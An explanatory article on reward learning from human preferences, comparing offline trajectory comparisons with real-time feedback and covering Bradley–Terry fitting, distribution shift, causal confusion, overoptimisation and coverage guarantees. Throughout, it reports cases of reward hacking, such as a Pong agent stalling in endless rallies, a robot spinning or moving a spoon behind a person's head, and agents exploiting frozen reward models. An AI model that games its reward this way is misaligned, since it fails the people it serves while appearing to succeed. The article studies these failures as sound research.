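# Preference comparisons and real-time feedback for reward learning: when offline trajectory comparisons are usable and when they are not

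## What are the two kinds of feedback, and what separates them?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. Training changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. Elsewhere, somebody has to write the reward as a formula, and formulas miss some of what people want. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, so it may cover the dirt up. Scoring well on the reward while failing to do what people wanted is called reward hacking. Reward learning replaces the hand-written formula with a model fitted to human judgments of the agent's behaviour.

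People can supply those judgments in two main ways. They can pick the better of two pieces of behaviour, or they can score the agent while it acts. Researchers often contrast these as "offline comparisons" and "real-time scores". Each label combines the kind of judgment a person gives with when they give it, which are separate choices.

### A robot that searches a room

Suppose a robot has to find a set of keys in a cluttered room. At every step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as turning left or lifting a cushion. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the action. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run, which starts at the door and ends when the robot reaches the keys or time runs out. A clip is a short piece of a trajectory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano,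 Leike and colleagues, 2017), a standard reference for the field, used clips of one to two seconds.

The owner of the keys wants a quick, thorough search that breaks nothing. Such a search is easy to recognise but hard to specify, so a rater, who is a person or a program standing in for one, judges samples of the robot's searching. A second network, the reward model, learns from these judgments to predict how highly people would rate any piece of behaviour. The policy then trains on these predictions, because no person could watch the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice that training may take.

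A comparison is a judgment such as "the clip where the robot opens the drawers in order is better than the clip where it circles the table". A real-time score is a number, or a good/bad signal, that a person gives while watching the robot search.

### Form and timing

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the difference in form "arity", meaning whether a rater evaluates one item alone or several relative to each other. Form is one of many ways to sort feedback, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, list nine dimensions. Timing varies independently of form, and Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, explicitly distinguish the two. They test the same rating method once on a dataset completed before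 training and once with ratings that arrive while the agent learns.

Comparisons can be collected at any point on the time scale. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies the purely offline case, in which the learner has a fixed set of trajectory pairs, each labelled 0 or 1, and cannot ask for more. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) collect comparisons during learning, in batches that an algorithm chooses to be informative. Batching lets several people answer at the same time. Christiano and colleagues collect comparisons continuously: the policy acts, people compare clips of its behaviour, and the reward model refits, all at the same time.

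Comparisons can also be collected while the robot is in use. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller et al., 2019), people walked in a motorised lower-body exoskeleton and, in the simplest version, said whether they liked the current trial more or less than the last one. The algorithm then chose the next gait. Wearers compared the trials from memory, without a recording. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li et al., 2026), an operator watches a robot arm at work and takes over with a hand controller when it goes wrong. The system stores the operator's action as preferred to the action the policy had just proposed in the same state, so every override is also a comparison.

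Scores cover the same range. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), annotators drew a curve over stored video of a robot to give frames a value between 0 and 1, covering hundreds of frames a minute. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), raters grade one clip at a time, for instance from "very bad" to "very good". Kharyal and colleagues collect such grades at intervals during training, more often early than late. To check their own method, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a program that reported each clip's true total reward. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), an observer slides a mouse pointer over a window to score an agent at every step as it hunts for treasure in a maze it can only partly see.

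| When the judgment comes | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*: stored pairs of trajectories | *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*: reward curves over stored video |
| In batches during training | Schlaginhaufen and colleagues: selected batches of trajectory pairs | Kharyal and colleagues: grades for single clips at intervals |
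| Continuously during training | Christiano and colleagues: pairs of clips of the agent's own behaviour | Christiano and colleagues: a program's total score for each clip |
| Within seconds of the act | Mo and colleagues: the operator's action over the robot's | Zhang and colleagues: a mouse pointer on a sliding scale |

Comparisons don't have to be offline, and historically most weren't. Wirth and colleagues describe learning from preferences as typically an interactive process between an expert and an algorithm. They treat a single pass over stored data as one variant, though they list several methods that work only with an initial dataset.

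The literature uses these labels less consistently than the table suggests. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) cites Christiano and colleagues among the methods that use offline datasets of comparisons. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) calls the same work "online" and objects that it keeps users in the training loop, where early exploration may expose them or the hardware to unsafe behaviour. Both descriptions can be correct because "online" has more than one meaning.

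### Three things that "online" can mean

"Online" feedback can mean three things. It can mean that the data are on-policy samples, produced by the policy being trained, regardless of who or what judges them. It can mean that people are still giving judgments during training. Or it can mean that a person is present when the agent acts.

These three properties don't always occur together. Suppose the robot practises all night in the empty room and a reward model, fitted to last month's comparisons, scores every search. The behaviour is new, but the labels are old and nobody is there. If the owner compares two of the night's clips the next morning, the labels are new too, but the owner was asleep when the robot acted. If the owner compares two of last month's clips instead, the labels are new but the behaviour is old. All three properties hold only when the owner is in the room, pressing a button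 as the robot lifts a cushion.

Published papers do not use "online" and "real time" consistently for these cases. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to "interactive, online" methods, but in the same list they ask that the agent not have to wait for the human, who need not be present continuously. Mo and colleagues use "online human preference" in their title to refer to feedback from an operator with a hand on the controls. Kharyal and colleagues write that an agent "receives feedback in real time" when raters label its trajectories periodically, which someone working with a live observer would hardly call real time.

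Refreshed comparisons are comparisons that people make during training, on the current policy's behaviour. Both the behaviour and the labels are new, but nobody has to be present when the agent acts. A fixed set of comparisons does not require offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy also learns only from recorded behaviour. The robot in the empty room, for example, used a fixed set of comparisons but still practised every night.

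### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison contains no number, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model assigns a reward to each step of a clip, and the sum over the clip is R. For clips A and B, the probability that the rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

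Suppose the robot opens the drawers in order in clip A, with summed rewards of 3, and circles the table in clip B, with summed rewards of 1. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. In the model, the remaining 0.12 is the chance that the rater chooses B through error or wavering. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

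Training the reward model runs this in reverse, starting from people's choices and adjusting the rewards until those choices become likely. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the penalty is about 0.13. If the rater picks B, it is about 2.1, and the fit will push the two rewards closer together or reverse their order. When a rater sees no difference, each clip commonly gets half a vote. *PrefO2O* (2026), a paper on transferring learned preferences from stored data to live training, still sums rewards over clips and applies Bradley–Terry.

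Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e to the power of R_A turns it into

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_B - R_A}}$$

and here only the difference between the two sums is left. Rewards of 13 and 11 give 0.88, and so do −97 and −99. No quantity of comparisons could tell these cases apart. The size of the gap is another matter. Doubling the rewards to 6 and 2 raises the probability to 0.98, so how consistently people choose does pin down how far apart two clips lie. The exoskeleton study by Tucker and colleagues uses a bell curve in place of the exponentials, and it too depends on nothing but the difference. The limit lies in the judgment itself. A person who picks A over B has given no information about whether either is any good, or, as White and colleagues put it, has no way to add "but they're both bad!"

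Comparisons leave the overall level of the reward undetermined. This doesn't matter if every search lasts equally long, because adding one point per second to every trajectory leaves their order unchanged. But if a search ends when the robot finds the keys, adding a point per second encourages the robot to take longer, and subtracting one encourages it to finish sooner. Christiano and colleagues normalize the predicted rewards to an average of zero and run all their tasks at fixed length. The formula also constrains only the total reward of each clip, so the reward model has to infer from many overlapping examples which second of a clip earned the rater's approval.

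A score measures how good a clip is, at least while the rater's scale stays the same. Scores also imply comparisons, because a clip scored 0.7 ranks above one scored 0.4. Wirth and colleagues note that a ranking can be derived from scores, but the scores can't be recovered from pairwise choices alone. Ji and Chen make use of this by converting real-time scores into comparisons afterward.

### Why real-time researchers set comparisons aside

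The case against comparisons in this literature is based on what data the agent has available. Zhang and colleagues write that comparison-based methods "require large datasets and parallel prompts" and so cannot support real-time guidance. Ji and Chen specify that the pairs have to come from an existing dataset or from parallel rollouts, which are several simultaneous runs of the policy.

On the search robot's first day in a new flat, the owner can see within seconds that a search is going well, but there is no earlier search on file to compare it with. The robot could search again, but by then the keys may be somewhere else and the policy will have changed. The searches in a pair also have to be roughly alike. If one begins at the sofa and the other at the door, the owner may prefer one only because it had the better starting place. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm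 that could cope with different starting states. That looks too strict, since the clips in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues generally started from different states and the agents still learned the tasks.

The argument applies to pairs of recordings, and it is a good reason not to wait for a dataset when an agent has to adapt within minutes, but it does not rule out all comparison. The exoskeleton wearer only has to remember one trial, and the operator of the robot arm compares against an action that the policy proposed a moment earlier. Both approaches have limits. Comparing from memory is easier when trials are alike, and two short walks in the same exoskeleton resemble each other far more than two searches of a cluttered room. An override is useful only while the operator's action is better than what the policy would do by itself, so Mo and colleagues' method gives the comparison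 less weight as the policy's own proposals catch up in estimated value. Overriding also requires someone who can steer the arm, whereas the owner of the keys only has to recognize a good search to score one.

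## How is a reward learned from comparisons, and why can a fixed set mislead?

Alongside their agents with refreshed comparisons, Christiano and colleagues trained some on comparisons from the start of training alone, and those agents did badly.

### The training loop

In the full method, three processes run at the same time. The first runs the policy and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts. The second cuts pairs of clips from the new trajectories and sends them to a rater, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". It discards the "can't tell" answers. The third refits the reward model to the stored answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy then trains on the updated rewards.

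The first clips come from a policy with random weights, so there is no skilled behaviour to compare. In the simulated robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage, and in the Atari games the first 500 did. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that judgments of newer behaviour carried enough weight.

The reward model averages the rescaled outputs of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The networks tend to differ most where the comparisons constrain them least, so the system uses their differences to choose which pairs of clips to show the rater. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict which clip the rater will prefer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

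Choosing questions by disagreement is sensible in principle but has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues found that it did worse than choosing pairs at random on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues went back to random pairs in their follow-up on nine Atari games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), because the ensemble brought no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates. Disagreement is still the most common rule of its kind, according to Zhou and Biyik's *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). They replace the ensemble with an estimate of uncertainty that takes less compute, and their rule gives lower priority to pairs that are hard to judge, since the answers reveal little about the reward.

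Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater almost never picks the worse clip when the gap is large. If the summed rewards differ by 10, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the choice, so Christiano and colleagues also assume that 10% of answers are coin flips. The predicted chance of a wrong answer then never falls below 5%. With a gap of 10, a slip adds a penalty of about 3 instead of 10, so a few careless answers can no longer dominate the fit.

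### What the method achieved

The simulated robots had eight tasks, such as running to the right or balancing a pole. Each task had a true reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure the result. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested this was because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually comes just before success. On a task with a four-legged robot, agents did better with human comparisons than with the program's because the researchers had told the raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

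Learning from comparisons was harder on Atari games. Human raters gave 5,500 comparisons on each of seven games, and a program gave a similar number in parallel runs. Agents trained on the program's comparisons came close to the performance of normal reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a good deal but never matched it. Agents trained on human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer comparisons from the program. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the game score.

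Comparisons also taught behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, an agent learned from 1,300 comparisons to keep its car level with the traffic, though changes in the background disrupted this.

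These are good results for so little feedback, but the human evidence is limited. Each curve for human raters shows a single run, and the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflip and the other new behaviours.

### Comparisons from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. One variant collected all its comparisons at the beginning of training. It used about as many as the full method, 700 on the robots and roughly 5,500 on Atari. A program gave the answers, so human error played no part. The policy kept training after that, but without new comparisons.

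The results are learning curves of true reward against training time, averaged over five runs on the robots and three on Atari. The paper describes this variant's results as "poor performance" but doesn't quantify the loss. On Pong, training on the fixed set sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any. It returned the ball in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

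Christiano and colleagues concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically", which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. They took the fixed set from a policy at the start of training, when it could barely play, and such a set is about the least useful one they could have chosen. The result shows that comparisons of clumsy play are a poor guide to skilled play. The experiment did not test a fixed set with clips from players of every level.

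### A Pong example with two features

A small model shows how the endless rally can come about. Suppose the reward model describes each clip by two numbers, the points S that the agent scores and the points L that it loses, and computes the clip's reward as

$$R = aS + bL$$

The true values are a = 1 and b = −1. An untrained agent misses most balls, so many of its clips contain a lost point and the others contain nothing of note. Suppose none contains a scored point. Then S is zero in every clip, and the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B becomes

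$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b(L_B - L_A)}}$$

The weight a has dropped out, so the comparisons determine only b. If the fit gives b = −3, the reward model predicts with 95% confidence that an uneventful clip beats one with a lost point. All values of a fit the data equally well, and further comparisons from the same stage, including any held back for testing, wouldn't rule any of them out.

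The policy depends on a. For example, we can compare a skilled style of play that scores 10 points and loses 2 with a rally in which nobody scores.

| Value of a | Chance that an uneventful clip beats a lost point | Reward for skilled play | Reward for the rally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 24 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.95 | −6 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.95 | −36 | 0 |

Under the true reward, skilled play earns 8 and the rally earns 0. Under the learned reward, the rally earns more than skilled play whenever a is below 0.6. Fitting methods usually penalise large weights, which pulls a towards zero when the comparisons don't constrain it. At zero, an agent that scored without ever losing a point would only tie with the rally, and any attack that risks losing a point would lower the expected reward. A deep network has no separate weight for scoring, so the reward for a scored point depends on how the network extrapolates.

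A better-informed rater would not have helped. The Pong instructions for human contractors listed knocking the ball past the opponent as good and letting it past one's own paddle as bad, but a rater who knows both rules can apply only the one relevant to the clips being compared.

A single new comparison corrects much of the error. If the rater prefers a clip with a scored point to an uneventful one, the penalty is 0.69 at a = 0 and shrinks as a rises, so fitting raises a. The policy must score occasionally to produce such a clip. If it has already settled into perfect rallies, every new pair shows two rallies, the rater calls a tie, and a does not change. Ibarz and colleagues observed this problem in the exploration-heavy games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from refreshed comparisons alone and needed recordings of human play to reach situations worth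 comparing.

A similar problem arises within each clip. Comparisons constrain only the clip's total reward, but Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that the policy usually trains on the reward of each step. Their method evaluates whole clips when it updates the policy as well, and it did better than established methods on simulated robot tasks.

### Why accuracy on the recorded clips is not enough

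The Pong example is an extreme case of distribution shift, in which a model meets data unlike the data that trained it. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that people label behaviour from one distribution, while the optimised policy produces behaviour from another. Accurate predictions on the labelled behaviour therefore don't guarantee accurate predictions on the policy's behaviour.

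Training makes this shift worse than an ordinary one because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including behaviour it scores too high by mistake. An unusual winter can also differ from a weather model's training data, but the model's mistakes don't influence the winter. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reward model's error "decision-dependent" because optimisation itself changes where the model has to extrapolate.

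Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on a long and varied history of comparisons is safe to freeze. Their full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the beginning and the rest during training. They took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent had a finished reward model from its first step, which should have made learning easier.

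The frozen model did not do significantly better than the model that kept learning on any of the nine games, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found loopholes, and their predicted reward rose steeply as their game score collapsed. With refreshed comparisons, the rater would have seen clips of this behaviour soon after it became common, and the next refit would have lowered its reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen models, but agents with refreshed comparisons also had temporary drops in score while predicted reward rose, especially when some of the rater's answers were wrong.

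This is stronger evidence than the Pong variant because these comparisons covered the whole of a successful run. It is also more favourable to fixed sets, since the frozen model did not collapse in the same way on the other six games. The three that failed may have done so because the new agent took a different route from the old one and reached situations the rater had never seen in the old agent's runs.

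*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes the same failure in language models once a policy drifts away from the reward model's training data. It proposes self-supervised updates to the reward model during training, using the current policy's own answers. This keeps the reward model's data up to date with the policy's behaviour but adds no new human judgment.

### Features that merely go along with preference

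In the Pong example, the clips never showed scoring. A reward model can also go wrong when the important feature is always present, if something irrelevant always appears with it. This is called causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates it with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lies to the right. An agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin, because nothing in training distinguishes the two.

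Tien, He and colleagues (2022) conducted the first systematic study of the problem in reward learning, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They gave the reward model favorable conditions, with 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks and inputs that contained everything needed to work out the true reward. The clips showed an expert policy with varying amounts of random noise added, and a program labelled them. They then compared policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

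| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reinforcement learning had worked as intended, but the learned reward was wrong. It gave this policy an average of 45.0 and gave the policy that reached the target 3.4. In the recorded clips, joint speed correlated slightly with success, so the reward model gave it a small positive value. This did little harm at the speeds in the clips, but a robot that spins very fast earns many times that small reward.

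The feeding robot shows that a relevant feature can also mislead. In most clips the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance between them. Moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head lowers that difference further, so the learned reward was higher for doing this than for feeding the person.

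Accuracy on held-back comparisons was a poor predictor of these failures. When Tien and colleagues added realistic noise to the answers, reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped the reaching robot a lot, but it couldn't help the feeding robot, which needed the input that was misleading. The agent also exploited a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour, and performance fell further.

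More recently, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. They put two cubes on a simulated table and always preferred the clip in which the robot handled the larger one. In the training clips for the picking task, the larger cube was always red. The standard reward model predicted 98% of new comparisons correctly when the larger cube was still red. When they swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 54%, about the level of guessing. With camera images as input, it fell from 83% to 17%. Accuracy that far below 50% means the model was mostly judging by colour, so it usually preferred the clip with the smaller cube, which was now red.

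The size of the drop varied between tasks. In the pushing task, accuracy stayed at 99% after the swap when the model used state data, such as the cubes' positions, instead of images. The experiment also linked colour and size perfectly, which would be rare in ordinary data. But it shows why a larger fixed set may be no better. The standard models improved only marginally between 200 and 2,000 comparisons per task. Every added comparison had the same link, so adding more could not separate colour from size.

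Attaching a reason to each comparison did help. Hwang and colleagues used reasons such as "the cube is larger" and trained the reward model to predict the choice from the part of its internal representation that matches the reason. In a version with two tasks that had opposite colour rules, this raised accuracy on the swapped picking task from 60% to 82%, and to 91% with 2,000 comparisons per task. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. A program wrote the reasons, so they were cleaner than people's reasons would be.

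Reward models for language models can make the same kind of mistake as in the red cube example. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports that they often favour longer answers even when those are no more helpful, and proposes adding carefully chosen ties to the comparisons. If two answers are equally good and one is twice as long, the model fits the tie best by giving both the same reward, which pushes the value it places on length towards zero. A tie between a red and a blue cube of equal size would fix the cube problem in the same way, but someone has to think of collecting that pair.

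### Optimising an imperfect reward too far

Even without an obvious false clue, every reward model is somewhat wrong, and the errors matter more the harder the policy optimises against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for language models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

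They did this in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the results had moved from the original policy. This is the average logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become. A value of 2.3 means that a typical answer is now about ten times more likely than before.

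The proxy score kept rising with distance. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α sets the initial rate of gain and β sets how quickly the gain declines as d grows. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, it reaches its maximum of 1 at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. Beyond that, the answers are worse than with no optimisation.

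Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to distribution shift. For instance, if longer answers are always better within the training data, a proxy may reward length without limit, even past the point where it helps. The curve therefore largely shows the same failure as the Pong and spinning robot examples, but measured as it gradually develops. Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimization would go toward answers that scored well by chance, but the gold score would still keep rising.

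With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Using four times as much data improved results substantially, while training for four passes over the same data gave no improvement.

The formula also gives a prediction for refreshed comparisons. Suppose the policy covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score increases by

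$$\beta d \ln k$$

The gain grows with both β and the distance, so it is largest where a fixed reward model would have failed most. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount to the gain. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they said that it must break down when the stages become very short.

Restraining the policy has had limited success. In their experiments, a penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. Training the policy directly on stored comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods. More elaborate safeguards can also reduce performance. In the benchmark of *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret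 Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a standard method that guards against the worst plausible errors reached a lower peak gold score than plain reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each dataset, they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation could reach. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only about 40%.

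The growth is slow, but its exact shape is less certain. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm 99.0%. That difference is too small to decide between them, although the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons fitted far worse, explaining 57%. Growth was still slow when the researchers added enough noise to the answers to change a third of the labels.

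There is a simple reason to expect slow growth. A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers. In the simplified model behind the rule, every answer has an independent true score drawn from a bell curve, so comparisons carry no information about answers outside the set. The best one can do is pick the best answer in it, and the maximum of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly with their number. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain can't exceed

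$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. With little optimisation, there is unused information in the comparisons. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase in K of about 2.3.

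The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the true scores. That assumption fits comparisons collected before training, but comparisons refreshed during training can concentrate on answers that earlier judgments favoured. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with tests on human labels and on policies trained against the reward.

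## When is a fixed set of comparisons enough?

Whether a fixed set of comparisons is enough depends partly on what is fixed. In a closed set, both the trajectories and the labels are fixed. In a stored pool, the trajectories are fixed but a rater is still available, so the learner can choose which ones the rater compares. With refreshed comparisons, new trajectories and labels keep arriving.

These arrangements differ in which gaps a learner can fill. In the Pong example, a stored pool of clips would be enough if at least one showed a scored point. Otherwise, the learner would need clips of new behaviour.

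### Coverage as a ratio

Coverage is how fully a dataset contains the situations and actions that the trained policy will produce. Theorists measure it by choosing a target policy, such as the best one available, and dividing how often that policy does something by how often the data contain it. Suppose the target policy for the key-searching robot always starts with the coat by the door. If the robot did this in 1% of the recorded searches, the ratio is 1/0.01, or 100. If it did so in half of them, the ratio is 2, and if it never did, the ratio is infinite. Theorists take the largest ratio over everything the target policy does, so a high number means poor coverage.

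Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this ratio into a guarantee. They bound the shortfall, which is the difference in expected reward between the target policy and the learned one. Without constants, and with a finite number M of candidate reward functions, the shortfall is at most about

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{C \ln M}{N}}$$

where N is the number of comparisons and C is the coverage ratio for whole trajectories. With C = 100, the learner needs 100 times as many comparisons as with C = 1 to get the same guarantee. Ten thousand comparisons are then worth no more than 100 comparisons of behaviour just like the target's. This is a worst case, and the true cost can be much lower if the candidate reward functions are simple. The formula also assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds to each action. If it has to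 learn that from the same data, a second error term appears, with its own coverage ratio.

The factor κ measures how flat the Bradley–Terry curve becomes when two trajectories differ greatly in total reward. It equals 2 + e^r + e^(−r), where r is the largest possible difference in total reward, so it is about 5 when r is 1 and about 150 when r is 5. When one trajectory is far better than another, nearly every rater picks it, so their choices provide little information about the size of the gap.

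The usefulness of comparisons also depends on how the two items in each pair differ. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as the speed and thoroughness of a search. As with scored points in the Pong example, comparisons can't determine the weight on thoroughness if both searches in every pair are equally thorough, even if the dataset contains many thorough searches. If the searches differ in thoroughness in only 1% of pairs, learning that weight takes about 100 times as many comparisons as it would if they differed by the same amount in every pair.

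### What pessimism buys

Pessimism here means distrusting behaviour that the data cover poorly. Suppose raters have compared each of two search methods with circling the table. Method A won 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and method B won its only comparison. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A's reward 0.85 above that of circling the table. It puts B's reward as high as the fitting procedure allows, because a single win is most likely if B always wins. A policy trained on this reward model will choose B.

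A pessimistic learner gives each method the lowest reward that is still plausible. At 95% confidence, A's true chance of winning is at least 68%, so its reward is at least 0.74 above the reward for circling the table. B's chance could be as low as 5%, which would put its reward 2.9 below it. The learner therefore chooses A.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't always fix a policy that optimizes the best-fitting reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which such a policy falls short of the optimal policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They also prove that, under their assumptions, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

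A pessimistic learner needs data with good coverage of only one good policy. A learner that optimises the fitted reward directly needs good coverage of every behaviour it might choose, since overestimating the reward of even one can ruin the result.

A fixed set of comparisons can also guarantee a minimum level of performance. Zhan and colleagues' learner considers every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. It evaluates each policy by its smallest advantage over the recorded behaviour under any of these functions. The recorded behaviour has an advantage of zero over itself, so the learner never has to choose a policy whose smallest advantage is negative. If the true reward is among the functions considered, the chosen policy does at least as well as the recorded behaviour, though this is a modest guarantee when that behaviour was poor.

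Searching through all plausible reward functions takes too much computation for neural networks, so practical methods approximate it. Zhu and colleagues point out that language-model developers already use one approximation when they penalise a policy for moving away from the original model. This approximation is crude because the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, not on whether the comparisons cover its new behaviour. That may be one reason why such a penalty worked no better than early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

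### Covering steps and covering whole trajectories

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the data contain the target policy's choice half the time at each step, independently of the other steps. The ratio at every step is 2. But only one trajectory in 1,024 contains all ten choices, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024.

Zhan and colleagues prove that ratios can multiply in this way and that good coverage of single steps is not always enough. For some datasets, the shortfall never drops below a constant, no matter how many comparisons are collected, even when the reward is a plain sum over steps.

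*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that per-step coverage can be enough for a pessimistic learner, so the relevant ratio in the ten-step example is 2. The proof assumes that the total reward is a sum over steps, that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that the learner's function classes are rich enough to represent the true rewards and values. It also assumes that one behaviour policy produced both trajectories in every pair, choosing each action from the current state alone.

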